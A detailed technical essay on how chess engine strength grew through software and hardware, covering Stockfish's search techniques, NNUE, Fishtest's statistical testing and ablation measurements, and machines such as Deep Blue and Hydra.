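A single compute-equivalent gain for a pair of engines can be misleading because the ratio depends on how much computing the engines have. Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, compared Stockfish 17.1 (2025) with Stockfish 1.9.1 (2010) at two levels of play. Kominek played matches of about 650 games between copies of the new version limited by search depth and copies limited by number of positions, to estimate how many positions were equivalent to a fixed depth.

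| Stockfish 17.1 | Equivalent for Stockfish 1.9.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 plies, about 8,000 positions a move | 4 million positions a move | 500 |
| 12 plies, about 32,000 positions a move | 256 million positions a move | 8,000 |

When the new version searched four times as many positions as before, the old one needed to search 64 times as many as before to keep up. If that pattern held at other speeds, the old engine's requirement would grow with the cube of the new engine's budget. Two points can't establish such a rule, but they show how adaptation might look in practice, since the ratio of old-engine to new-engine positions is 16 times larger at the higher level for the same pair of engines.

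Some small tests by Blass, in a related forum thread with Kominek, fit the pattern. Blass proposed matches in which the old version's budget grows with the square of the new one's. He tried 10,000 positions for the new version against 10 million for the old one, then 20,000 against 40 million. After a few games, he couldn't tell which side was better in either match. Under a cube rule based on Kominek's figures, the old engine would need about 7 million and 58 million positions for an even match, so it should be slightly ahead in the first pairing and slightly behind in the second.

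Dividing the time between each pair of engines by the number of doublings gives a rough pace for software progress:

| Engines | Computing ratio | Months of software progress per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Shredder 10 and Komodo 8, 2006–2014 | more than 50 | under 17 |
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish, 2005–2020 | more than 1,000 | under 18 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, 2013–2021 | 32 | 19 |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1, 2010–2025, lower level | 500 | 19 |
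| The same versions, higher level | 8,000 | 13 |

The figures for Stockfish 17.1 somewhat overstate its advantage because they count positions, and its neural network makes each position slower to search. According to a measurement in Zhukov and syzygy's 2025 exchange, it searches about 35% as many positions a second as Stockfish 6. Measured in time, the ratios of 500 and 8,000 might be about a third as large, which would lengthen the doubling times to roughly 23 and 15 months.

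That is still faster than in Hippke's comparison, where processors became eight times faster in eight years, doubling in speed every 32 months. His factor of 32 for software also comes from blitz games. If the ratio between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 grows with computing power as it does in Kominek's figures, games at tournament speed would give a larger factor, and hardware would account for less than a third of the gain.

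## Removing or adding one technique at a time

In Zhukov's match, fifteen years of software progress were worth as much as a more than 1,000-fold increase in computing, but the match can't show which software changes were responsible. To measure the effect of a single technique, programmers disable it in an engine, or add it to one that lacks it, and play the two versions against each other on equal hardware. The result holds only for the engine and speed tested.

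### Move ordering and transposition tables

Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* describes the usual ways of guessing which move is best, so that alpha-beta search can try it first. Captures come early, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, because a capture often refutes a bad move. The killer heuristic stores, for each level of the tree, two moves that recently caused a cutoff there, meaning they were good enough for the search to skip the remaining moves. Jonathan Schaeffer's history heuristic keeps a counter for every pair of squares a piece might move between, and raises it whenever that move proves good anywhere in the tree.

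The hash table of searched positions is also called a transposition table, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For each position, it stores a score, the depth of the search behind it, the best move found, and whether the score is exact or only a bound. If the stored search was deep enough, the engine can often reuse the score. Otherwise, it tries the stored move first.

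To find positions quickly, the engine gives each combination of piece and square a random number and merges the numbers for all the pieces on the board into one key. It merges them with exclusive-or, an operation that cancels a number when applied to it twice. When a knight moves, the engine can therefore update the key without going over the whole board. It merges in the number for the knight's old square again, which removes it, and then merges in the number for the new square.

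Engines fill the table by iterative deepening. They search to one ply, then two, then three, and each pass supplies moves to try first in the next. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised that the whole series often took less time than a direct search to the final depth.

Schaeffer (1989), in *The History Heuristic and Alpha-Beta Search Enhancements in Practice*, tested six search enhancements in all 64 combinations of on and off. Schaeffer ran every combination at depths of two to five plies and the promising ones at six to eight, using the equivalent of 2,000 hours on a VAX-11/780, a common minicomputer of the time. Tsan-sheng Hsu (2014), who is not the Hsu who designed Deep Blue's chips, describes the design of the experiment in *Transposition Table, History Heuristic, and other Search Enhancements*.

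| Enhancement | What it does | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| History heuristic | Tries moves that worked elsewhere | Good, but weaker after seven plies |
| Transposition table | Reuses earlier results | Better as depth increases |
| Knowledge heuristic | Orders moves by chess rules | Similar to history, for 5% more time |
| Refutation tables | Retry the replies that worked in the last pass | Constant, apparently worse than a transposition table |
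| Aspiration search | Starts with alpha and beta close together | Small benefit |
| Killer heuristic | Tries recent cutoff moves from the same level | A special case of the history heuristic |

The history heuristic and the transposition table together gave 99% of the possible reduction in tree size at depths up to eight. Adding a third enhancement helped very little, even though several were effective on their own, because the first two had already brought the search close to the minimum tree.

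Tree size is a fair measure of these techniques because they normally don't change which move the engine chooses at a given depth. The ratio of tree sizes with and without a technique is close to its compute-equivalent gain, apart from the time the technique takes to run. The ratio doesn't measure the value of techniques that change the move, so programmers have to test those by playing games.

### Quiescence search

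When the main search reaches its full depth, engines run a quiescence search that follows captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm enough to evaluate. This avoids mistakes like the queen capture in Shannon's example, which come from evaluating a position in the middle of an exchange.

In quiescence search, the side to move may "stand pat" instead of capturing, which means accepting the evaluation of the position as it is. The search compares that score with the results of the captures. Without this option, an engine with only bad captures available would score the position as if it had to lose material. Quiescence search examines extra positions to make the evaluation more reliable, so counting positions alone would make it look like a disadvantage. Marsland notes, though, that some commercial programs did well without quiescence search by calculating the outcome of an exchange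 directly.

### Pruning that can go wrong

Alpha-beta search skips only branches that can't affect the choice of move. Most of the reduction in tree size since its introduction has come from skipping branches that probably won't affect it, or searching them less deeply.

Null-move pruning assumes that moving is nearly always better than passing. Suppose it is White's turn and beta, the score Black can already hold White to, is 1. The engine lets White pass and searches Black's replies to a reduced depth. If White still gets at least 1, a real move would presumably do at least as well, so the engine stops searching the position. The test is usually three plies shallower than a normal search, two from the reduction and one from the pass. At a branching factor of 5.9, it takes about 1/200 as much computation.

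Null-move pruning assumes that making a move is better than passing, which is false in zugzwang. Zugzwang happens mostly in endgames, so engines commonly switch the technique off when few pieces remain. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) proposed continuing with a shallower search after a successful null move instead of stopping at once. In the paper's experiments, this built a smaller tree than standard null-move pruning, solved more tactical positions and handled zugzwang. But when Robert Hyatt tested the idea in games with his engine Crafty, he found no gain and possibly a loss of a couple of Elo points, as he reported in the forum thread *verified null move*. Both results can be right, because zugzwang is rare in ordinary games and tactical test positions reward accuracy more than games do. Stockfish later used verification only at depths of 14 plies or more.

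Late move reductions rely on good move ordering. An engine searches the first three or four moves to full depth. If none causes a cutoff, it searches most of the others less deeply and repeats the search at full depth only for a move that turns out better than expected. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, the technique became popular in 2005, when code using it was published for the engines Fruit and Glaurung.

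*Deep Futility Pruning* explains that futility pruning extends standing pat to positions a few plies above the quiescence search. The engine stops searching a position if its evaluation exceeds beta by a safe margin. A related rule skips quiet moves when the evaluation is so far below alpha that none of them could plausibly make up the difference.

In 1991 Marsland judged forward pruning, the general name for discarding branches on a guess, to be mostly unreliable and best avoided, though he thought the null move might prove valuable. Programmers now regard it as indispensable. OttoLau (2025), in *Only alphabeta engine*, asked other engine authors how strong an engine could be without it. Richard Delorme replied with the gains he had measured in his simple engine Dumb:

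| Technique | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| Late move reductions | 259 |
| Null-move pruning | 92 |
| Razoring (giving up early on hopeless positions) | 50 |
| Late move pruning (skipping late moves entirely) | 27 |
| Futility pruning | 18 |
| ProbCut (stopping when a shallow search is far above beta) | 8 |

Syzygy, another participant, had removed all such pruning from Cfish, a translation of Stockfish into C. The resulting engine, Cripplefish, was 800 points weaker in tests.

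At equal depth, however, the full search is stronger. The developer of the engine Andscacs recalled that at ten plies his engine without pruning was perhaps 200 points better than the normal version. The normal version needed only two or three more plies to win, and the gap at equal depth shrank as both searched deeper. If the gap also shrinks in other engines, forward pruning reduces accuracy less on faster computers, so Marsland's advice may have suited the computers of his time better than today's.

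### How many games a small gain needs

Most changes to a modern engine are worth one or two Elo points. A two-point gain raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. If half the games are draws and each game is independent, a match needs about 60,000 games to reduce its 95% margin of error to two Elo points.

Stockfish's developers run such matches on Fishtest, which distributes games to computers that volunteers lend to the project. By the release of Stockfish 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the project. Engines play each opening twice, switching colours, and counting the two games as a pair removes much of the luck. When an opening favours White, each engine often wins once and the results cancel. In the test described below, counting by pairs halved the variance and therefore the number of games needed, to about 30,000.

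Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The test compares two hypotheses about a change, for example that it gains nothing and that it gains two points. As results arrive, Fishtest calculates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. It accepts the change if the LLR reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the LLR falls to −2.94. These limits, ±ln(0.95/0.05), keep the chance of error to about 5% if either hypothesis is exactly right.

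The points in the hypotheses are normalized Elo, which measures a gain against the random variation between games. If s is the score and σ the standard deviation per game, then

t = (s − 0.5) / σ

and normalized Elo is about 347t. For small gains, the LLR after N games is approximately

LLR ≈ N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

where t₀ and t₁ are the values under the two hypotheses.

*Dev Builds » 20240709-1626* (Shawn Xu, 2024) reports a test of a small adjustment to late move reductions. In short games, the new version won 84,751, lost 84,014 and drew 159,427, a score of 50.11%. The paired results give a σ of 0.254, so t is 0.0044, or 1.5 normalized points. The hypotheses were 0 and 2 normalized points, so t₀ is 0 and t₁ is 0.0058. The formula then gives an LLR of 2.93, the value Fishtest recorded when it accepted the change after 328,192 games. The adjustment then had to pass a second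 test in longer games, with stricter hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, which took another 56,748 games.

In ordinary Elo the measured gain was 0.8 points in the short games and 2.2 in the long ones. At the short test's variance, an ordinary point is worth about two normalized ones, and the average length of a test depends on the true gain as follows:

| True gain, ordinary Elo | Average games in the short test |
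|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 260,000 |
| 1 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 26,000 |

By this calculation, testing a change worth two points takes about 60,000 short games and 65,000 long ones. Tests take longest when the true gain is midway between the two hypothesized gains.

The Stockfish project reports testing nearly 13,000 changes for version 15 and keeping the best 200. If each of two tests has a 5% chance of passing a worthless change, at most about one worthless change in 400 would pass both, or about 30 out of 13,000, so most of the 200 were probably real improvements. But a test that stops at a favourable moment tends to overstate the gain, so adding up the measured gains of accepted changes would exaggerate progress.

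Developers also use Fishtest to remove code, which only requires showing that the engine doesn't lose strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240715-1135* (2024) records a test of removing a depth threshold from one pruning rule, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25. The change passed after 114,464 short games and 67,746 long ones, with measured gains of 0.4 and 0.9 ordinary Elo points. Passing such a test doesn't establish that the removed code was useless when developers added it.

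### Prices for Stockfish's features

In 2018 the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele switched off the parts of the engine's search one at a time and played 60,000 games for each, at ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second a move (*Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*). The results have a margin of error of about 1.8 Elo points. Razoring was worth 2 points. Singular extensions, which search a move more deeply when it is clearly better than every alternative, were worth 60.

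Developers repeated the exercise in later years, with 20,000 games for each feature in the tests that VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, and bmc4 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, describe. They wrote the results into the source code as comments:

| Feature removed | 2018 | January 2020 | After the December 2021 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late move reductions | | | 98 |
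| All pruning at shallow depth | 170 | 200 | 98 |
| Singular extensions | 60 | | 58 |
| Futility pruning | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Null-move pruning | | | 22 |
| ProbCut | | | 4 |

The value of futility pruning rose by 20 points between the first two measurements, although only the margins in its code had changed. VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. By the end of 2021 its value had halved. Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in the meantime may be part of the reason, but a change of opening positions would also affect these figures. The 2021 tests used a balanced set of openings, while the update by FauziAkram (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820*, used an unbalanced set.

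In January 2025 the project deleted the figures from its code. FauziAkram (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250125-1929*, called them completely outdated and potentially misleading.

### Automatic tuning

Every pruning rule contains numbers, such as the margin at which a position counts as futile, and the best value for one depends on the others. Stockfish's developers tune them with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The program shifts all the values at once by small random amounts, plays games between that version and one with the opposite shifts, and moves every value slightly towards the winner's. Each step takes the same number of games however many values there are. A single game gives very little information about any one value, but the random effects average out over tens of thousands of games.

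Linmiao Xu (2023) used SPSA to retune five numbers in the shallow pruning rules, with games of 45 seconds a side (*Dev Builds » 20231024-1546*). Before neural networks, developers tuned the weights of hand-written evaluation functions in the same way. Another method adjusts the weights until the evaluations of stored positions best predict the results of the games they came from.

Tuned values depend on the speed of the games used to tune them. One contributor tuned Stockfish's search over 150,000 games at a very long time control. *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (Chaly, 2022) reports that the new values did very badly in short games but were tested in longer ones anyway, because several of the rules were known to behave differently with more time. Stockfish's code has since marked certain values as optimised for games of at least three minutes a side, with a warning to test changes to them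 at that length. This is adaptation in Christiano's sense, and some of it consists only of changing numbers in the same program.

### NNUE

The largest recent step was replacing Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function with a neural network, which judges positions more accurately but needs far more arithmetic. An engine may evaluate a million positions a second, so NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) keeps the computation manageable by reusing work from the previous position.

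The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square. Each input has its own column of weights, and the first layer adds up the columns for all the pieces on the board:

a = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here b is a fixed starting column and w₁ to wₙ are the columns for the n pieces. The first layer is by far the largest, but a move hardly changes its inputs. If a knight goes from f3 to e5, the new total is

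a′ = a − w(knight, f3) + w(knight, e5)

An ordinary move requires one subtraction and one addition instead of up to 30 additions, and a capture requires one more subtraction. The engine must recalculate the small layers that follow in full. King moves require more computation because the inputs also depend on the king's position.

Stockfish's developers measured the value of incremental updating by switching it off in a 2023 version. Speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, and the engine lost about 68 Elo points in games of 60 seconds a side.

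Stockfish's first neural network roughly halved the engine's search speed in August 2020, yet the engine gained at least 80 Elo points. At the time, doubling the search speed was worth something like 70 to 145 points, depending on the time control. The better evaluation must therefore have been worth about 150 to 225 points at an equal number of positions searched, and the slower search cancelled roughly half of that gain.

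The developers' tournament of old versions, with games of five seconds a side, shows how unusual the step was:

| Stockfish version | Gain over the previous version, unbalanced openings | Balanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 87 |
| 9 | 47 | 40 |
| 10 | 57 | 56 |
| 11 | 32 | 24 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | 174 | 174 |
| 13 | 71 | 65 |
| 14 | 77 | 67 |
| 15 | 74 | 42 |

Version 12 gained more than the 80 points because it also included the search improvements made since version 11 and better networks than the first one. Self-play may inflate all these figures.

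Stockfish 15 introduced the fourth generation of the engine's network. Version 16 used training data from Leela and skipped calculations involving zeros so that a larger network could run quickly. Version 16.1, on the eighth version of the design, added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge and gained up to 27 points over version 16. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17. Each release also changed the search, so these gains are upper limits on the networks' contribution only if the search changes did not weaken play.

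According to *Stockfish NNUE*, one person or a small group could build a strong network in a few days. But producing the training data also takes computing power, which makes it harder to credit software alone.

### Why the prices do not add up

Late move reductions, shallow pruning, futility pruning, null-move pruning and ProbCut were worth a combined 247 points in Stockfish after the 2021 update. Removing all forward pruning from Cfish weakened it by 800 points. Differences in the engines' ages and test conditions are unlikely to explain this threefold gap.

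The 2021 figures include a cleaner example, pruning at shallow depth, which consists of six rules. Switching the rules off one at a time reduced the engine's strength by 7, 0, 9, 2, 9 and 3 points, a total of 30. Switching off all six together reduced it by 98. When only one rule is missing, the others remove most of the branches it would have removed, so testing rules one at a time measures only the part of each rule's effect that the others can't replace.

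Some invented ratings show how far the method matters when two techniques overlap:

| Engine | Rating |
|---|---|
| Neither technique | 2000 |
| A only | 2150 |
| B only | 2150 |
| Both | 2200 |

Together, the two techniques add 200 points to the bare engine. Removing either one from the finished engine lowers its rating by 50, so removal tests give a total of 100. Adding either one alone to the bare engine raises its rating by 150, for a total of 300. Adding them in sequence gives the correct total of 200, but 150 of those points go to whichever was added first. Delorme's figures for Dumb add up to 454, close to his total of about 450, which suggests that he measured the techniques in sequence. If so, a different order would have given different figures for each technique.

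Techniques can also depend on each other. Late move reductions are safe only if the engine searches good moves early, so they would help an engine with poor move ordering very little, and move ordering matters more in an engine that uses them. Removing either one therefore also reduces the benefit of the other, so the losses measured by removing each separately add up to more than the loss from removing both.

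NNUE reduced the benefit of older components. In games with ten seconds a side, endgame tables covering up to six pieces added 16 rating points to Stockfish 11, 7 to Stockfish 12 and 3 to Stockfish 15. The tables were the same, but the network had learned much of what they contain.

Decades of work on hand-written evaluation had made chess engines much stronger, but by 2023 the hand-written function added almost nothing to Stockfish's strength. Stockfish kept it for positions that one side was clearly winning, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. It made up about a quarter of the code by the time the developers deleted it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the deletion weakened Stockfish by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points.

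The Elo value of a technique also depends on speed. VandeVondele found that the value of futility pruning varied with the time control while that of singular extensions stayed much the same, the opposite of what VandeVondele had expected. For techniques that lower the branching factor, the formula for search depth suggests why speed should matter. If an engine searches a million positions, it reaches about 8 plies at a branching factor of 5.9 and 20 at a factor of 2, a difference of 12. With a billion positions, the difference is 18. But each ply adds less Elo at greater depth, so the gain from the technique could rise or fall as speed increases.

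### Engines written by coding agents

Another approach is to compare many engines with different features. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, including COBOL, the typesetting language TeX and the deliberately awkward Brainfuck. The prompts contained no chess knowledge, but the agents used the same basic design in every language, though they chose different versions of features such as quiescence search and transposition tables.

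Acher and Jézéquel recorded each engine's features from its source code. They measured strength in a common tournament, with five outside engines of known rating to set the rating scale, because the agents' own estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The agents had played too few games against each opponent, at time controls too short for their engines to search to a reliable depth. A few engines also called an existing chess library instead of computing the moves themselves, so a feature list needs checking against the code that runs.

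Only engines in mainstream compiled languages, such as C and Rust, reached 1900 to 2100 Elo. Engines in more exotic languages were hundreds or thousands of points weaker, although every language had at least one working engine with many features. Slow execution could explain much of this gap. Hippke measured a gain of 225 points per doubling of speed for Stockfish 8 at very low speeds. At that rate, an engine 100 times slower would lose about 1,500 points with the same techniques.

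The comparison can't show how much any one feature contributes to an engine's strength. Acher and Jézéquel list six influences that are hard to separate, including how well the agent knew the language, how much effort each engine received, and how certain features tend to appear in certain languages. An engine with late move reductions might be stronger because of them, or because it was written in Rust. The source code and tournament software are public, so someone could switch off the same feature in each engine and replay the games to see how the feature's value changes across a wide range of speeds.

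## Special-purpose chess machines against ordinary processors

Engines written in slow programming languages play weakly partly because they examine few positions. To examine more, several teams built circuits designed only to play chess. Their machines are close to a natural experiment on the effect of speed, because the designers kept the standard alpha-beta search and ran it much faster than an ordinary processor could. However, speed was not the only difference, since the circuits also let designers add chess knowledge with little loss of speed, and each machine had its own software.

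### Moves and evaluations in a few clock cycles

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, the machine later used for the first depth matches, at Bell Labs. In 1983 it became the first computer to reach master level. An ordinary program generates moves by looping over the pieces and the squares they can reach. Belle generated moves with circuits instead. Hsu used the same basic algorithm in Deep Blue's chips in the 1990s.

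Hsu's move generator is an 8 × 8 grid of cells, one for each square of the board, and each cell stores a code for the piece on it. The circuit finds a capture in two steps:

1. Every piece of the side to move sends out signals in the directions it attacks. Signals from bishops, rooks and queens pass through empty squares. Each enemy piece that receives a signal becomes a candidate, and the circuit picks the most valuable one.
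2. The chosen square sends signals back out, as if it held a piece that could move in every possible way. The circuit picks the least valuable piece that can make the capture.

This produces captures in roughly the order that alpha-beta search needs. The circuit works out all the moves to deliver one, which would be far too slow in software but takes no extra time here because all 64 cells work at once.

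Deep Blue's chips had two ways of evaluating a position. A fast evaluation added up the largest terms, such as the values of the pieces on their squares, in a single clock cycle. A slower one scanned the board a column at a time for features such as pins, pawn structure and king safety, and took 11 cycles. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slower one.

The chess chip spent an average of about ten cycles of 40 to 50 nanoseconds on each position, so it searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. By Hsu's account, the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro searched 7% to 14% as many, which works out to 500 to 1,300 clock cycles per position. The chip searched roughly ten times as many positions as the PC with a clock about one-eighth as fast.

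That advantage multiplies the number of positions an engine can search by a constant factor, but the search tree still grows exponentially with depth. At a branching factor of 5.9, a tenfold speed-up adds only 1.3 plies.

Fixed circuits are also hard to change. The first Deep Blue chip took three years to design, and the team then revised it heavily for the 1997 match. Hsu let software adjust the weight of each evaluation feature, and the team changed some weights between games against Kasparov. Hsu also added a connection for an external circuit that could recognise new features, but the team didn't use it in the match.

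### From HiTech to Deep Blue

| Machine | Year | Special circuits | Positions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTech | 1988 | 64 move-generator chips, one for each square, and other modules | 165,000 |
| ChipTest | 1987 | Hsu's single-chip move generator | 400,000–500,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1990 | The same move generator | 750,000 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1995 | 14 chess processors | 3–5 million |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 480 chips, each able to search by itself | 200 million |
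| Hydra | 2005 | A reprogrammable chip in each of 32 computers | 150 million |

The teams were small. Six people worked on HiTech at Carnegie Mellon University, under Hans Berliner, and four on Hydra.

The special-purpose machine HiTech rose from master to senior master between September 1985 and July 1988 with no change to its hardware. The thresholds for those ranks are 200 points apart on the US scale. At lower ratings, Belle had gained about 200 points from each extra ply of search, which required about six times the speed. The improvements to HiTech's program were therefore worth roughly a sixfold increase in speed, or more if extra plies helped less at HiTech's level. Berliner attributed the rise to better use of the machine's existing resources.

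In 1988 HiTech also became the first computer to win a match against a grandmaster, beating Arnold Denker 3½–½. The win was weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because Denker was 74, largely retired and badly out of form. Deep Thought provided more convincing evidence that year, when it won a prize for grandmaster-level play with a US rating above 2650 over 25 consecutive games.

Hsu had wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. By the time of Deep Blue, he no longer thought speed was enough. In 1984 Cray Blitz, a program on a Cray supercomputer, had lost 4–0 to David Levy, a human player of similar strength who knew how to exploit its weaknesses. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their first match, in 1996, but Kasparov found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu put as much adjustable chess knowledge on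 the chip as would fit and made speed the second priority. The team could have made the whole system two to four times faster with more work on its software, but spent the time on chess knowledge.

### What Deep Blue left to software

Deep Blue combined 480 chess chips with 30 general-purpose processors. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies in software, and all 30 searched the next four. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search. Software therefore covered eight of the 12 plies but handled less than 1% of the positions.

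The team therefore put its most complicated search methods in the software, where they hardly slowed the machine. The software searched forcing lines, in which one side has few sensible replies, much more deeply than other lines. In 1997 these extensions reached about 40 plies, while the ordinary search reached about 12. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) listed several main reasons for Deep Blue's success, only some of which concern speed: the extensions, the chess chip, parallel search, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

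The chips lacked several things that software engines had or would soon have. Hsu had some evidence that Deep Blue would play much better if the extensions continued down to the quiescence search, but building them into the chip seemed too risky in the time available. None of the chip's four main parts was a transposition table. The search was also largely brute force. The 1997 chips could discard irrelevant moves in the last few plies before the quiescence search, but Deep Blue used neither the null-move pruning nor the late move reductions that later made engines highly selective.

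Deep Blue's equivalent in ordinary computing is hard to estimate. In 1995, its designers estimated that its work on each position was equivalent to 2,000 to 3,000 ordinary instructions. Hsu put the figure for the revised chip at up to 40,000, and on that basis rated the whole machine at 8 trillion operations a second. At 2,500 instructions per position, the same number of positions per second would give only 0.5 trillion. The revised chip did more work on each position, but Hsu used the maximum of 40,000 as the average, so 8 trillion is probably too high.

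### One slow chip against PC programs

A hardware bug accidentally provided the best test of what the circuits added besides speed. In early 1997, the team ran a single chip at 70% of its normal clock speed, and the bug cut its efficiency to between 10% and 20%. As a result, the chip searched about as many positions a second as the fastest PC program. It won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs, which ran on a Pentium Pro. From these results, Hsu was about 95% confident that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs.

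Both sides searched about the same number of positions, so search speed can't explain the result. The chip probably won because it evaluated each position better. This wasn't a win for software on equal hardware, because the chip did far more work on each position. At 40,000 instructions a position, a Pentium Pro would have had to execute 6 to 14 billion instructions a second to match the chip's speed, but it could execute only a few hundred million.

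The team played 30 more games against PC programs, using either a single chip or Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the full machine. Over all 40 games, the chess chips scored 95%, which put them 300 to 500 rating points ahead. Hsu warned that this score was a poor measure of the chips' true strength, because they had repeatedly exploited the same positional weaknesses in the PC programs. The games still show that PC programs were well behind the chips at the start of 1997, even if the gap was smaller than the score suggests.

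### Brutus and Hydra

Christian Donninger's Brutus and its successor Hydra used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) instead of fixed chips. An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks joined by programmable switches, so the designer can rewire it by loading a new configuration, without manufacturing a new chip.

The attraction of an FPGA was that a designer could add chess knowledge to an engine with little loss of speed, whereas on a PC each addition slows the search. ChessBase, which was paying for the project, overstated this advantage in *What is Brutus?* (2002), claiming that knowledge could be added "in any quantity" without losing speed. In a 2004 post to a computer chess forum, Steffan explained that extra knowledge adds no clock cycles but takes up more of the chip and may lower the clock frequency slightly. Space was also limited, as the design filled 75% of the lookup tables that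 make up the chip's logic, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *FPGA*.

Donninger also had to limit communication between the FPGA and the rest of the computer. Marc Boulé had earlier built an FPGA that only generated moves, so his program had to send it a command to get each move. Donninger put the last three plies of the search on the FPGA, along with quiescence search and evaluation, so that it could work for a long time on each request. Like Deep Blue's chips, his FPGA needed only a few clock cycles for each position, nine at most.

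Brutus scored 50% in its first tournament, at Paderborn in early 2002, and came third in that year's world computer championship. In February 2004 Hydra won at Paderborn with 6½ points out of 7, ahead of Fritz and Shredder, two of the best PC programs. Two months later, it finished second to Shredder at Leiden.

Hydra and Shredder played an eight-game match in Abu Dhabi in August 2004. Hydra had 16 processors, each running at 3.06 GHz and assisted by FPGA cards. Shredder ran on a server with four ordinary processors and searched almost two million positions a second. ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* (2004) reports that Hydra won 5½–2½, with three wins and five draws. That score corresponds to a lead of 137 Elo points, but with so few games the 95% range runs from about 15 to 310.

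A lead of 137 points looks small given the difference in speed. The 32-computer Hydra of 2005 searched about 150 million positions a second, so 16 computers might have searched 75 million, or 37 times as many as Shredder. At 70 points per doubling, that speed advantage would add about 365 points to an otherwise equal engine. Shredder's software may have made up much of the difference, although the match was too short to be sure and the two engines did different amounts of work on each position.

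Donninger thought Shredder played the endgame better than Hydra, which supports the idea that Shredder's software was strong. Shredder also searched very selectively, cutting off lines that held no tactical threats. Donninger thought this could make it miss positional ideas, so he had Hydra cut fewer lines. Shredder's author, Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, thought Hydra made better use of its many processors, so the match did not measure the FPGAs alone.

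The match also showed the advantage of reprogrammable chips. In the fifth game, a special evaluation rule for bishops on opposite colours led Hydra into a bad endgame. Donninger fixed the rule during the match, as ChessBase's *All about the Hydra chess project* (2004) describes. Deep Blue's team could change the weight of such a rule between games, but changing its logic would have required a new chip or the unused external circuit.

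### How ordinary computers caught up

PC processors became faster and also better suited to chess. Regan explains that 64-bit processors made it efficient to represent the board as bitboards, which are 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square. A program can then use a couple of arithmetic operations to find where a rook can move, instead of checking each square in turn.

Suppose a White rook is on b2 and the second rank occupies bits 8 to 15 of the number, from a2 to h2. On an empty rank the rook can reach bits 8 and 10 to 15. If another White piece stands on e2, which is bit 12, the program subtracts 1 from the number for e2, giving a number with bits 0 to 11 set. Keeping only the bits that this number shares with the rook's empty-rank moves leaves bits 8, 10 and 11, which are a2, c2 and d2. The calculation takes two machine cycles. Processors later gained single instructions for other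 common steps, such as counting the bits set in a number. Regan judges that such changes reduced the advantage of special chess hardware.

Better search methods mattered too, even on special-purpose machines. Hydra, which used null-move pruning, searched slightly fewer positions a second than Deep Blue but reached an average depth of about 18 plies, compared with Deep Blue's 12. With alpha-beta search alone, six more plies would require a machine about 40,000 times faster, which is more than faster circuits could realistically provide. The two depths are not strictly comparable, because Deep Blue spent much of its effort on forcing lines that went far beyond 12 plies.

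Nobody can say exactly when a program on an ordinary computer became as strong as Deep Blue, because the 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov. Matches against strong human players provide rough limits:

| Date | Machine or program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | Won 3½–2½ |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz 7, commercially available computer | Vladimir Kramnik | Drew 4–4 |
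| June 2005 | Hydra, 32 computers | Michael Adams | Won 5½–½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, commercially available computer | Vladimir Kramnik | Won |

Hsu put Deep Blue's performance at about 2875 but did not take the figure too seriously. Its six games against Kasparov are consistent with a rating anywhere from about 2670 to 3130. Deep Fritz's eight games against Kramnik in 2002 leave a similar margin of error. Even if Kasparov and Kramnik had been equally strong, a comparison of the two machines based on these matches would have an error of about 250 points either way. The matches also differed in how well the humans understood their opponents. Kramnik won two games in 2002 by playing quietly for long-term advantages that the computer couldn't detect, and lost another through a blunder.

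The rating gap gives a separate estimate of when PC programs caught up with Deep Blue. In early 1997, Deep Blue's chips led them by 300 to 500 points. At the Swedish rating list's long-run pace of 50 points a year, PC programs would have closed that gap in six to ten years, between 2003 and 2007. The true date could be later, because the full Deep Blue was stronger than the versions that played the games used to measure the gap, or earlier, because the chips inflated the gap by repeatedly exploiting the same weaknesses. Together with the matches, this estimate makes 2002 to 2007 the most likely period, and Pocket Fritz's results on a phone make a date after 2009 hard to defend. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1990s PC, but that software did not exist then.

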